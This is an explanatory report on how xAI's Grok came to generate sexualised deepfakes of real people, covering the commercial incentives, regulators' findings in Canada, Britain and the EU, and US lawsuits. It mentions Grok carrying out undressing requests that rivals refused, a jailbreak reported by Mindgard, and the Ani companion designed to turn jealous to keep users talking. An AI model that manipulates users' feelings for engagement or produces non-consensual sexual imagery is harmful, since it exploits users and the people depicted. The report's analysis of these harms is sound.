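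Musk's personal role is less certain than some retellings suggest. Dodds writes in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, an article for the Independent, that Musk reportedly told engineers to emphasise sexual features. The Post's article doesn't report such an order. It says that Musk pressed for popularity and time spent by users, and that xAI embraced sexual material as part of that push. Ashley St. Clair told the Post that Musk often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". The word is slang for unapologetically provocative and doesn't specifically mean sexual. St. Clair is suing xAI and is in a custody dispute with Musk.

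### The warnings inside X

According to two of the Post's sources, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The Post doesn't say that it saw the messages. But there were also public warnings, including a June 2025 post on X about Grok undressing women that drew more than 27 million views.

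X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's small AI safety team worked on preventing major harms such as those from cyberweapons, and a few senior leaders handled much of the remaining safety work. Three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before the "Edit Image" button appeared on X. The Post doesn't give their reasons.

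The states that sued in November allege that the company deliberately left its safeguards weak. The Post's evidence is consistent with that, but also with a badly organised company where many people knew of the problem and nobody was responsible for fixing it. Either way, the warnings make it hard to defend xAI's own assessment that the risk of sexualised deepfakes was "low".

### The commercial argument

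xAI entered the market late. The leading AI companies already had years of work behind them, and for a long time Grok's app sat dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's rankings. Those competitors mostly refused sexual requests, which left people who wanted such material with few mainstream options. A company willing to serve them could gain users without having to build a better model than OpenAI's. It could then charge the keenest users for a subscription.

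The "user active seconds" metric, which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot, strengthens this argument. A 50-minute role-play with Ani adds 3,000 seconds, as much as 150 fact lookups of 20 seconds each. By this measure, a chatbot that answers quickly and well can score worse than one that keeps people talking. The metric is a better explanation for the companions than for the image tools, because a request to undress someone takes only a moment to type.

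Grok did gain users. Its average daily app downloads from 1 to 19 January 2026 were 72% higher than in the same days of December, according to figures the Post cites from the research firm Sensor Tower, and the app climbed into Apple's top ten. But the rise doesn't show how many people came for sexual material, because the undressing scandal had put Grok in the news worldwide and Musk was promoting a new model. The rise also may not have lasted, since web visits fell between January and May, and SpaceX told investors that Grok had been through periods of declining downloads and activity.

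There is less evidence for the last step, revenue. The Nation (2026) reported in January that X was selling the image generator as part of an $8 monthly subscription, which one British activist called "the monetization of abuse". SpaceX reported that its AI business as a whole, including X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Covering that loss with $8 subscriptions would take more than 100 million new subscribers, even if serving them cost nothing. xAI also sells more expensive plans, but sexual content could hardly have paid for its data centres.

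Sexual content was probably valuable to xAI as a way to gain users. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta and now teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that AI companies are "trying to demonstrate that their user bases are really growing". Showing such growth would have helped xAI's owner, SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

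### The risks SpaceX disclosed

Before the sale, SpaceX had to tell investors about the strategy's risks. Its May filing listed the Spicy and Unhinged modes as risks, and the warning remained in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version from 3 June. SpaceX lists non-consensual imagery, lawsuits, regulatory action, "user or advertiser backlash" and limits on its ability to distribute its products. It adds that new laws might force it to restrict or discontinue "less constrained modes".

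The filing shows that by May 2026 management recognised the danger and had chosen to keep the modes. PC Gamer points out that companies are legally required to disclose such risks, so the warning is not an admission that xAI broke any law. In the same chapter, SpaceX also warns that its planned business on the Moon may never develop.

Some of these consequences had already begun to appear. Users, and later the city of Baltimore, had sued over Grok's images, and SpaceX acknowledges that regulators have cut off its access to some markets. US lawmakers had demanded that Apple and Google's owner, Alphabet, remove Grok and X from their app stores, according to The Jerusalem Post. Removal would have severely hurt a product that depends on phone users, but Apple evidently did not comply, since Dodds found Grok in sixth place among free apps in Apple's US store in early February.

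The effect on advertisers and business customers is harder to see. SpaceX says that X's advertisers generally make no long-term commitments, so they can leave quickly if they dislike what appears beside their advertisements. It also acknowledges that it has a "limited number of customers" for its AI products compared with some competitors. It doesn't blame sexual content for this, and a late entrant would have fewer customers anyway. But a bank or school choosing a chatbot for its staff has an obvious reason to avoid one known for pornography. Revenue in the AI business was $91 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so the scandal did not cause overall revenue to collapse, though growth elsewhere could hide some lost advertising.

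### What the $530 million covers

As of 31 December 2025, SpaceX had accrued $530 million for its litigation in general, meaning it had recorded the cost in advance because it would probably have to pay and could estimate the amount. IBTimes UK reported that SpaceX had earmarked the money for legal liabilities "tied to Grok", which is a common mistake. The earliest Grok lawsuit named in the filing dates from 23 January 2026.

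The same note in the accounts describes disputes over patents, music copyright, privacy and European rules for online platforms. Two of these had led to specific sums before the end of 2025. A US court had awarded $172 million in damages and interest in a patent case against Twitter, and the European Commission had fined X and related parties €120 million in a case that began long before the Grok crisis. The companies are challenging both sums, which total a little over $300 million, and SpaceX doesn't say how much it set aside for either.

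The mistake is easy to make because the figure comes directly after the paragraph on the Grok lawsuits. Part of the sum could concern Grok, since accounting rules can require a company to record a loss for events before the end of the year even if the lawsuit comes later, and the wave of undressing requests began in late December. But the accrual shrank to $399 million by 31 March, even though three Grok lawsuits were filed in the meantime. By August it had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

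SpaceX says it can't yet estimate the possible losses in its other cases, so a large judgment over Grok's images could come on top of the amount it has set aside.

### The case for allowing adult content

Adults in many countries can legally write, draw and buy erotic material. The main objection to Grok's deepfakes is that the people shown didn't consent, which doesn't apply to pictures of invented adults. A blanket ban on sexual content also blocks some harmless requests.

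Musk also objects to censorship more broadly. He promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considers "woke", and xAI gave it an edgy, sometimes vulgar sense of humour from the start. When British ministers threatened X with action over the images in January 2026, he accused them of looking for an excuse to censor. His principle that Grok should obey each country's laws fits this outlook, since it leaves the limits to legislators rather than to a company's taste.

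This is a good argument against a law that bans erotic AI images of invented adults. It is less persuasive as a criticism of OpenAI, because adults can still use another tool when OpenAI refuses. It also doesn't justify sexual images of real people, which Musk's own standard excludes. It fits Ani badly too, because an adult can want an erotic story without wanting a character that xAI designed to become jealous. The jealousy serves xAI's interest in keeping people online more than it serves anyone's freedom.

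Other companies have moved towards adult content, but not as far as xAI. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. The launch slipped into 2026, and OpenAI's newer image generator, Images 2.5, still blocks erotic images. Harris told the Post that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people but were now relaxing that restriction. OpenAI has allowed pictures of adult public figures since March 2025. It therefore lets users depict real people but not sexual scenes, whereas xAI allowed both in the same tool and had to rely on filters to keep users from combining them.

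### Whether adult content leads to abuse of real people

Permitting adult content makes sexualised deepfakes more likely in at least three ways. A model trained on labelled nudes can generate a more convincing body for a real person's face. Dropping a general ban on nudity removes a safeguard that could catch deepfakes other safeguards miss. And a chatbot known for sexual pictures attracts people looking for them, some of whom will want pictures of a real person, such as a classmate or a film star.

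But the abuse on X did not depend on permission for nudity. It began before Spicy mode existed, with pictures of women in underwear and bikinis. Two design mistakes, which a company with no interest in pornography could also have made, mattered at least as much. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that building the editing tools into X allowed sexual images to spread at unprecedented speed and scale. Common Sense Media found that the @Grok account had weaker content rules than the app.

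Comparisons with other chatbots don't settle the question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests that Grok accepted in Reuters' test, but their makers differ from xAI in more than their policies on sexual content. Two of the Post's sources said that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on teams like xAI's safety team of two or three. A fair test would need a chatbot from a company that allows sexual images of invented adults and also invests heavily in protecting real people, and Reuters' test didn't include one.

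The best evidence that the two can be separated comes from Grok. xAI kept offering Spicy mode after January, yet images of undressed real people became less common on X. Researchers told WIRED that new filters appeared to be one reason. The separation was far from complete, since WIRED still found sexual videos of famous women on Grok.com in June.

xAI could separate the two more thoroughly by confining nudity to a mode that accepts no uploaded photos and rejects the names of real people. The model would then have little to go on for a private person's face. Users could still describe a celebrity without naming her, so xAI would also need to compare finished pictures with a database of famous faces. Adults would lose the ability to make erotic pictures of themselves, because the software can't tell them apart from someone who has uploaded a photo of an ex-partner.

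## What regulators decided about responsibility

On 11 June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the fullest decision by any regulator on Grok's images. It directly addresses who is responsible for a picture when a user types the request and a company's software makes it, a question that also arises in the British and European cases.

### The Canadian argument on consent

The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, applied the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. The Act applies to X Corp. and xAI, although they are American companies, because their websites and apps have users and paying subscribers in Canada.

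Dufresne's first question was whether the companies had valid consent to use people's information to make sexualised deepfakes. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A deepfake of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even if what it shows is false.
2. A business generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm.
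3. Sexualised deepfakes meet all three conditions.
4. X Corp. and xAI collect, use and disclose the information, and they do so as part of a business.
5. Neither company obtained consent.

It follows that both companies broke the law.

Any one of the conditions in the second step would have been enough. On expectations, Dufresne reasoned that people who post a holiday photo for their friends do not expect a stranger to make it sexual, and that some of those shown had never posted the photo themselves. The companies conceded the fifth step, since they have no process for obtaining consent.

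X Corp. and xAI disputed the fourth. X Corp. argued that when someone tells @Grok to make a picture, any use of personal information is "initiated and determined by the user". xAI likewise said that the person who enters the prompt is the one collecting, using or disclosing the information. Both also argued that PIPEDA would not require the companies to obtain consent, because users make the pictures for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

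The commissioner answered by citing the companies' privacy policies. xAI's policy says it may collect users' prompts, the images they upload and Grok's outputs to provide its service. X Corp.'s policy says it similarly collects users' posts and their interactions with other people's posts. Users supply the photo and the instruction, but the companies receive both and "enable their use" through a tool they built, host and offer commercially.

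This answer is hard to dispute on collection, because xAI's servers receive the photo. A user's artistic purpose also doesn't make xAI's business less commercial. The companies have a stronger argument on use, since someone who rents out a camera is not usually responsible for what the customer photographs, and both companies said they never intended Grok to make such pictures. But Grok does much more than a camera. It generates a fake body for the person in the photo, and the @Grok account, which xAI operates, then publishes the result. Dufresne also didn't have to show that users were blameless, since a user and a company can both be responsible for the same picture.

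The argument would be weaker against a developer that only publishes a model for people to run on their own computers, because that developer never receives the photo.

The second condition may also apply to images that aren't explicit. The commissioner investigated only sexualised deepfakes, meaning explicit ones, but a woman who posts a holiday photo doesn't expect a stranger to replace her dress with a bikini either. That edit would therefore seem to require her express consent too. Most of the pictures that caused the January crisis were of this kind.

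### Whether the purpose was appropriate

PIPEDA also forbids outright any use of personal information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. Dufresne judged this using a Federal Court test with four factors: how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a legitimate need, whether it could achieve the same end less intrusively at comparable cost, and whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy.

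Commissioner Dufresne accepted that X Corp. and xAI have a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that allows non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. With proper safeguards from the start, the companies could probably have kept the tool and prevented the abuse. Dufresne thought this would have cost about as much, but gave no figures. The refusals by ChatGPT and Gemini in Reuters' January test give the claim some support, though OpenAI did not have to accommodate anything like Spicy mode.

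Dufresne acknowledged that checking consent may be impractical on a social network or a freely available chatbot. He did not accept this as an excuse, because the companies had created the difficulty by how they built and released Grok. Since they cannot check consent, the law in practice requires them to block Grok from making sexualised deepfakes.

X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, Grok Imagine's predecessor, but did not update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model was introduced and more than two months after the crisis began. In the updated version, the company wrote that the incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". Dufresne disagreed because he considered the response too slow.

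### Well-founded, and not resolved

The commissioner made five recommendations, and the companies rejected the one that would have had an immediate effect on users.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine until the companies show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image tools and other new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies said they already had such processes and were refining them |
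| Commission an independent audit of the safeguards on all three services, with statistics | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular, proactive monitoring for sexualised deepfakes | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on user warnings, on ways to report problems and on risk assessments | Three months | Accepted |

The companies argued that their newer safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026. The companies also promised quarterly reports, but these go to the commissioner, so the public may never see the figures.

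The formal result was that the complaints were "well-founded (and not resolved)". "Well-founded" means that the companies broke the law, and "not resolved" means that by June they had not shown that they had fixed the problem. The companies said their measures would improve detection and prevention over time, but Dufresne pointed out that this is not evidence that the measures work.

X Corp. and xAI said they were taking "all reasonable steps", but the commissioner wanted proof that the safeguards were effective in "fully mitigating" the problem. No image generator could meet that standard if taken literally, because every filter lets something through. Requiring a maximum failure rate would have been fairer. But the companies were in a poor position to make this objection because they had supplied so few usable figures themselves.

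A company that refuses a recommendation faces no immediate penalty. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Privacy Commissioner Dufresne cannot issue orders under the current law and has asked Parliament for the power to do so and to impose fines. His office would have to go to court to force a suspension, a process he called "lengthy" and "expensive" at a press conference reported in BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

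The day before the findings came out, the Canadian government introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social networks and AI chatbots. According to BetaKit, it would create a Canadian Digital Safety Commission with the power to fine companies and give them orders. Including chatbots matters because a law written only for social networks might not apply to standalone Grok. The government also plans to reform the privacy law separately.

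### The cases in Britain and the EU

None of the main British and European investigations appears to have produced a decision by early December 2026. Most concern X, and only some also concern xAI.

| Authority | Under investigation | Main question | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain | X's provider | Whether X protected British users from illegal content | Narrowed the case on 14 October |
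| Information Commissioner, Britain | X and xAI | Whether they handled personal data lawfully and with proper safeguards | Opened the case on 3 February |
| European Commission | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Opened the case on 26 January |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's provider | Whether X complied with EU data protection law | Opened the case in February |
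| Paris prosecutors | X, xAI, their parent company and two individuals | Whether they committed crimes | Passed the case to investigating judges in May |

### Why Ofcom left out standalone Grok

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires a social network to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. X therefore has duties concerning a deepfake on its network regardless of who made it, so Ofcom does not have to decide whether the user or the company "generated" the picture.

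This approach is limited because the duties depend on people sharing content with one another. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act does apply to a chatbot, a picture it makes for one user without searching the internet is usually outside the duties on illegal content. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable" to investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok.

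Pornography is an exception, because a service that publishes it must use effective age checks to keep children out. In February, Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI under this rule. Ofcom could therefore have acted against standalone Grok for letting children see pornography, but not for making sexual deepfakes of adults.

Ofcom's conclusion covered only the making of images. Ofcom also explained that the Act can cover a chatbot's pictures if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Standalone Grok lets users create public links, like those WIRED reviewed in June. One could argue that a Grok.com page becomes user-generated content once its creator shares it, but Ofcom did not explain in its statement why the links would or wouldn't count. In the United States, one could similarly argue that Grok.com is a "covered platform" under the Take It Down Act.

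According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced on 17 February that its researchers would carry out a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it managed. The audit could provide valuable evidence because a regulator, unlike journalists, can both test a service repeatedly and demand the company's internal records. Ofcom's October account of the case does not give the audit's results.

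### The October narrowing

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records that on 14 October the regulator stopped pursuing the part of the case about protecting children from harmful but legal content, chiefly pornography. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could open age-restricted pornography on X, but only under specific conditions. X fixed the flaw after Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

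Sexual images of children remain in scope after the change, because they are illegal content and Ofcom kept X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom set the other duties aside without finding that X had complied with them, and it may return to them.

After nine months, the case was more manageable but still at an early stage. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom had promised another update before the end of 2026, and the case was still open at the start of December. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make advertisers or payment companies withdraw from a service, or internet providers block it. Ofcom has said it would seek a block only rarely, because of the effect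 on freedom of expression.

### Other British measures

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation on 3 February. It covers xAI as well as X, and both the development and deployment of Grok. The office is examining whether the companies used people's data lawfully and fairly and whether they built in safeguards against harmful edits, which makes this the British case closest to the Canadian one. Unlike Ofcom, the office can deal with standalone Grok, because its investigation does not depend on whether users can share pictures with one another.

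Since 6 February 2026, Britain has also made it an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. Sharing or threatening to share such an image was already an offence, including when AI had made it. The ban on requests matters in Grok cases because a defendant might otherwise argue that the software, not the user, created the picture. The new offence puts responsibility on the individual user, as Musk did in January. That doesn't conflict with X's duties, but it helps only if the police can find the user.

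In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. As worded, this warning too is about images spreading on a platform, not software making them.

### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Very large platforms such as X must identify, analyse and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, which include the spread of illegal content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions or assesses Grok as a potential risk. One of them classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", saying that X had the risk under control.

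Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X's and xAI's services and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a "related system" that X had to assess. This rejects the argument X might make that Grok is xAI's product and not part of X's platform. The conclusion is plainly right for the @Grok account and the chatbot inside X. Standalone Grok is a harder case, but X's "Edit Image" button sent users there, and Grok has a button for posting its pictures on X. X could therefore hardly have assessed the risk of sexual deepfakes on its network without considering standalone Grok, where people made some of them.

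Even on this reading, the Commission would be enforcing X's duties as a platform. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that the DSA can address an AI tool built into a platform, as Grok was, but not separate nudification apps. A ruling against X would not automatically oblige xAI to change Grok.com, which people can use without visiting X.

On 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle still referred to its outcome as a future event. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law on child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal kind of content, it will struggle with disputed subjects such as disinformation. The US government is also pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly. The delay alone doesn't show that this pressure has worked, since Ofcom's case has taken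 as long.

### The Irish and French investigations

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for the EU on X because it supervises the company that provides X in Europe. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says the Irish inquiry is about xAI, but the official statement it quotes names only X's provider. The inquiry covers four articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law: the principles of data processing, the need for a legal basis, the duty to design products with data protection in mind, and the duty to assess high-risk processing.

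The last of these could be the simplest to decide, because the GDPR requires the assessment before the processing starts. If X had no better assessment for Europe than the document it showed the Canadian commissioner, which did not cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, it would have little defence on this point. But X may have had a separate European assessment.

Italy's data protection authority has taken a position on consent close to the Canadian one. Its December 2025 measures on deepfakes required both an ordinary legal basis and one of the extra conditions that the GDPR sets for especially sensitive data. Explicit consent is one of those conditions, and it is hard to think of another that would apply to a sexual deepfake.

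Paris prosecutors already had a criminal investigation into X under way when two members of parliament wrote to them about Grok's deepfakes on 2 January. The prosecutors added the complaint to that case and said the offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. On 3 February French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists other suspicions in the same case, including that X had boosted far-right extremist content.

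Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. By 7 May, investigating judges, who have wider powers than prosecutors, had taken over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place X Corp., xAI and their parent company under formal investigation, along with Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, which would make them all official suspects. If Musk or Yaccarino fails to appear when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect. The judges can still drop the case after naming someone an official suspect.

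This is the only one of these proceedings that could lead to a personal penalty for Musk. To impose one, a court would normally have to establish what he knew and did, which is much harder than showing that a company's safeguards failed. The case also covers much more than deepfakes, so even a conviction might not be about Grok's images.

### The EU's ban on nudification

A new prohibition in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the law, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. The law that added the prohibition entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so companies had four months to prepare.

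Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new wording. It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two situations. One is that such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudification app. The other applies to general tools such as Grok, and it has two parts:

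- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical changes to the system; and
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This rule deals with responsibility more directly than the older laws do. xAI can't escape responsibility simply by showing that a user wrote the prompt, because foreseeable misuse is part of the test. Blaming "adversarial users" doesn't help much either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states in its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, that safeguards must also take account of foreseeable ways round them. The rule covers standalone Grok because it applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a social network.

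Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This standard is more realistic than the Canadian demand for full mitigation. Because safeguards must match the state of the art, a regulator could also ask why Grok complied with requests that its competitors refused. The word "demonstrably" should make it harder for a company to rely on safeguards without giving figures for how well they work.

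The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear, because neither the new articles nor the recitals set a number of attempts. An outcome is reproducible on any reading if the prompt works four times out of five. The jailbreak that worked for Mindgard in July but not for Axios's journalists is a harder case.

### What the EU ban leaves out

The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people from the ban if the pictures show neither intimate parts nor explicit sexual activity. The ban therefore does not cover an edit that puts a classmate in an ordinary bikini, or many of the pictures from January. Exposed buttocks and female nipples count as intimate parts, so the ban would probably cover some of the pictures for which users requested transparent or very small bikinis.

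The ban is meant to stop material like the photorealistic nude and sexual videos of famous women that WIRED found in June. It probably doesn't cover the image of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a partly clothed captive, because her clothes may have covered the parts of her body that the law protects. The fantasy scene alone would not exempt the image, since realism depends on whether the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, however absurd the surroundings. The ban excludes cartoonish pictures and nudes of people who don't exist, so xAI can keep Spicy mode in the EU if it can keep real people out of it.

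Users have a narrower responsibility than providers. The law forbids a "deployer" from using a system for the purpose of making the banned material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses Grok to digitally undress a classmate would normally be dealt with under national criminal law instead.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. This objection is strong for X, because the DSA already required the platform to deal with the risk before @Grok's images spread. It is weaker for Grok.com and for separate nudification apps, which the DSA may not reach. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. McNamara's claim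 that the ban is "stopping it at source", quoted in Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), was therefore too hopeful for the ban's first days.

One day is not much time to judge a law, and being able to open a website doesn't show whether it would still undress a real person for a European user. National market surveillance authorities, which already check whether products meet EU rules, will do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authorities do not yet have final guidance on what the ban means. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

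## The lawsuits over Grok's images

In the United States, the argument over who is responsible for Grok's images has moved mainly into the courts. People shown in the images have sued xAI over how it designed Grok, while one city and two states have sued over what the companies told consumers. xAI has also sued a victim, a user and the state of Minnesota. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether xAI or X Corp. is liable for the images, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what the companies did and intended remain allegations. In the Netherlands, the Amsterdam District Court has already ruled against the companies in the case that Offlimits brought.

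| Who sued | Defendant | When and where (2026) | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | xAI | 15 January, New York | Grok is a defective product |
| Jane Doe, for a proposed class | xAI | 23 January, federal court in California | xAI released Grok without proper safeguards |
| Baltimore | xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX | 24 March, Maryland state court | The companies misled consumers about Grok's safety |
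| xAI | A Grok user | July, federal court in Texas | The user must pay for his victims' lawsuits against xAI |
| xAI | Minnesota | 27 July, federal court in Minnesota | The state's ban on nudification tools violates free speech |
| Oregon and Virginia, separately | SpaceX, X Corp. and xAI | 23 November, each state's own courts | The companies chose weak safeguards and misled consumers about them |

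### St. Clair's product liability claim

St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the day after X announced its restrictions. Newsday reports that she wants damages and a court order to stop xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists claims for defective design, manufacture and marketing, as well as negligence and unjust enrichment.

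St. Clair alleges that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to The Verge. A design defect affects every product built to the same plan, while a manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a car that leaves the factory with a loose brake cable. The design claim suits Grok better, because it did not take a faulty copy of the software to put a woman in a bikini on request.

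The rules differ between states, but a plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was feasible and that the dangerous one caused the harm. In Reuters' January test, other chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted, which is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. xAI's own January restrictions are harder to use as evidence, because federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff cite a later repair as proof that the original design was defective. Allowing that would discourage companies from making repairs. A plaintiff may cite the repair to show feasibility, but only if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible.

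Causation is harder to show. A user has to type the request, so xAI can argue that the user's deliberate wrongdoing caused the injury. That argument is weaker if xAI could have foreseen the wrongdoing, and both 404 Media's May 2025 report and xAI's own privacy assessment suggest that it could.

St. Clair may also have to persuade a court that software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead on that basis, but other courts don't have to follow that decision.

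### The class actions

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, if a judge agrees the claims are alike enough to try together. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe accuses xAI of humiliating and sexually exploiting women and girls through Grok. She alleges that xAI knew the danger but chose to "capitalize on the internet's seemingly insatiable appetite" for sexualised images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

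This kind of suit fits the scale of the abuse, since few women could afford to sue a large company alone over one bikini picture. But xAI will probably argue that the claims differ too much to be heard together. Some pictures showed nudity and others swimwear, and some of the people pictured had asked for the edits. Many victims may not know that a picture of them exists.

Other plaintiffs have sued over images of children. One, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used a photo of her at age 11 to make more than 7,000 abuse images with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). She also alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. Proving this would help her establish causation, because it would connect the abuse to Grok's weak safeguards as well as to her stepfather's intentions.

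In another proposed class action, a survivor alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images the model itself generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Outsiders can't check this without xAI's training records, which a court could order the company to produce. If the allegation is true, xAI could not blame users for that part of the harm, because users don't ask the company to train on the images.

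### Where the victims can sue

xAI's terms require users to sue the company in federal court in Texas. On the day St. Clair filed her suit, xAI moved it from state court to federal court in Manhattan and countersued her in Texas for breaking the terms, according to Newsday. She has asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying", Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* notes. xAI wants the suit to continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

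St. Clair has so far failed to keep her case in New York. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a judge refused to pause its transfer to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene. The judge found that she had not shown her petition was likely to succeed.

The women in the California class action have done better. A judge let them keep their names secret because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A deepfake victim who has to sue under her own name may draw more people to the pictures. Later, apparently in late September, a judge declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The outcomes may differ because a woman whose photo a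 stranger uploaded may never have accepted xAI's terms.

### From warning letters to consumer protection suits

State attorneys general began by sending letters. On 16 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had just opened an investigation, demanded that xAI act immediately to stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

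The 35 attorneys general, including those of Oregon and Virginia, asked xAI how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images and what it would do about the users responsible. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says they also wanted X users to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content. At least one performer had found that blocking Grok didn't work.

Baltimore sued xAI in March, and its lawyers say it is the largest city to do so, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. It alleges that xAI broke the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) asks for civil penalties and an injunction, a court order to stop the violations. The case is about what the companies told consumers, so the city avoids some of the difficulties that victims face. It doesn't have to prove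 that Grok is a product or identify the women in the pictures.

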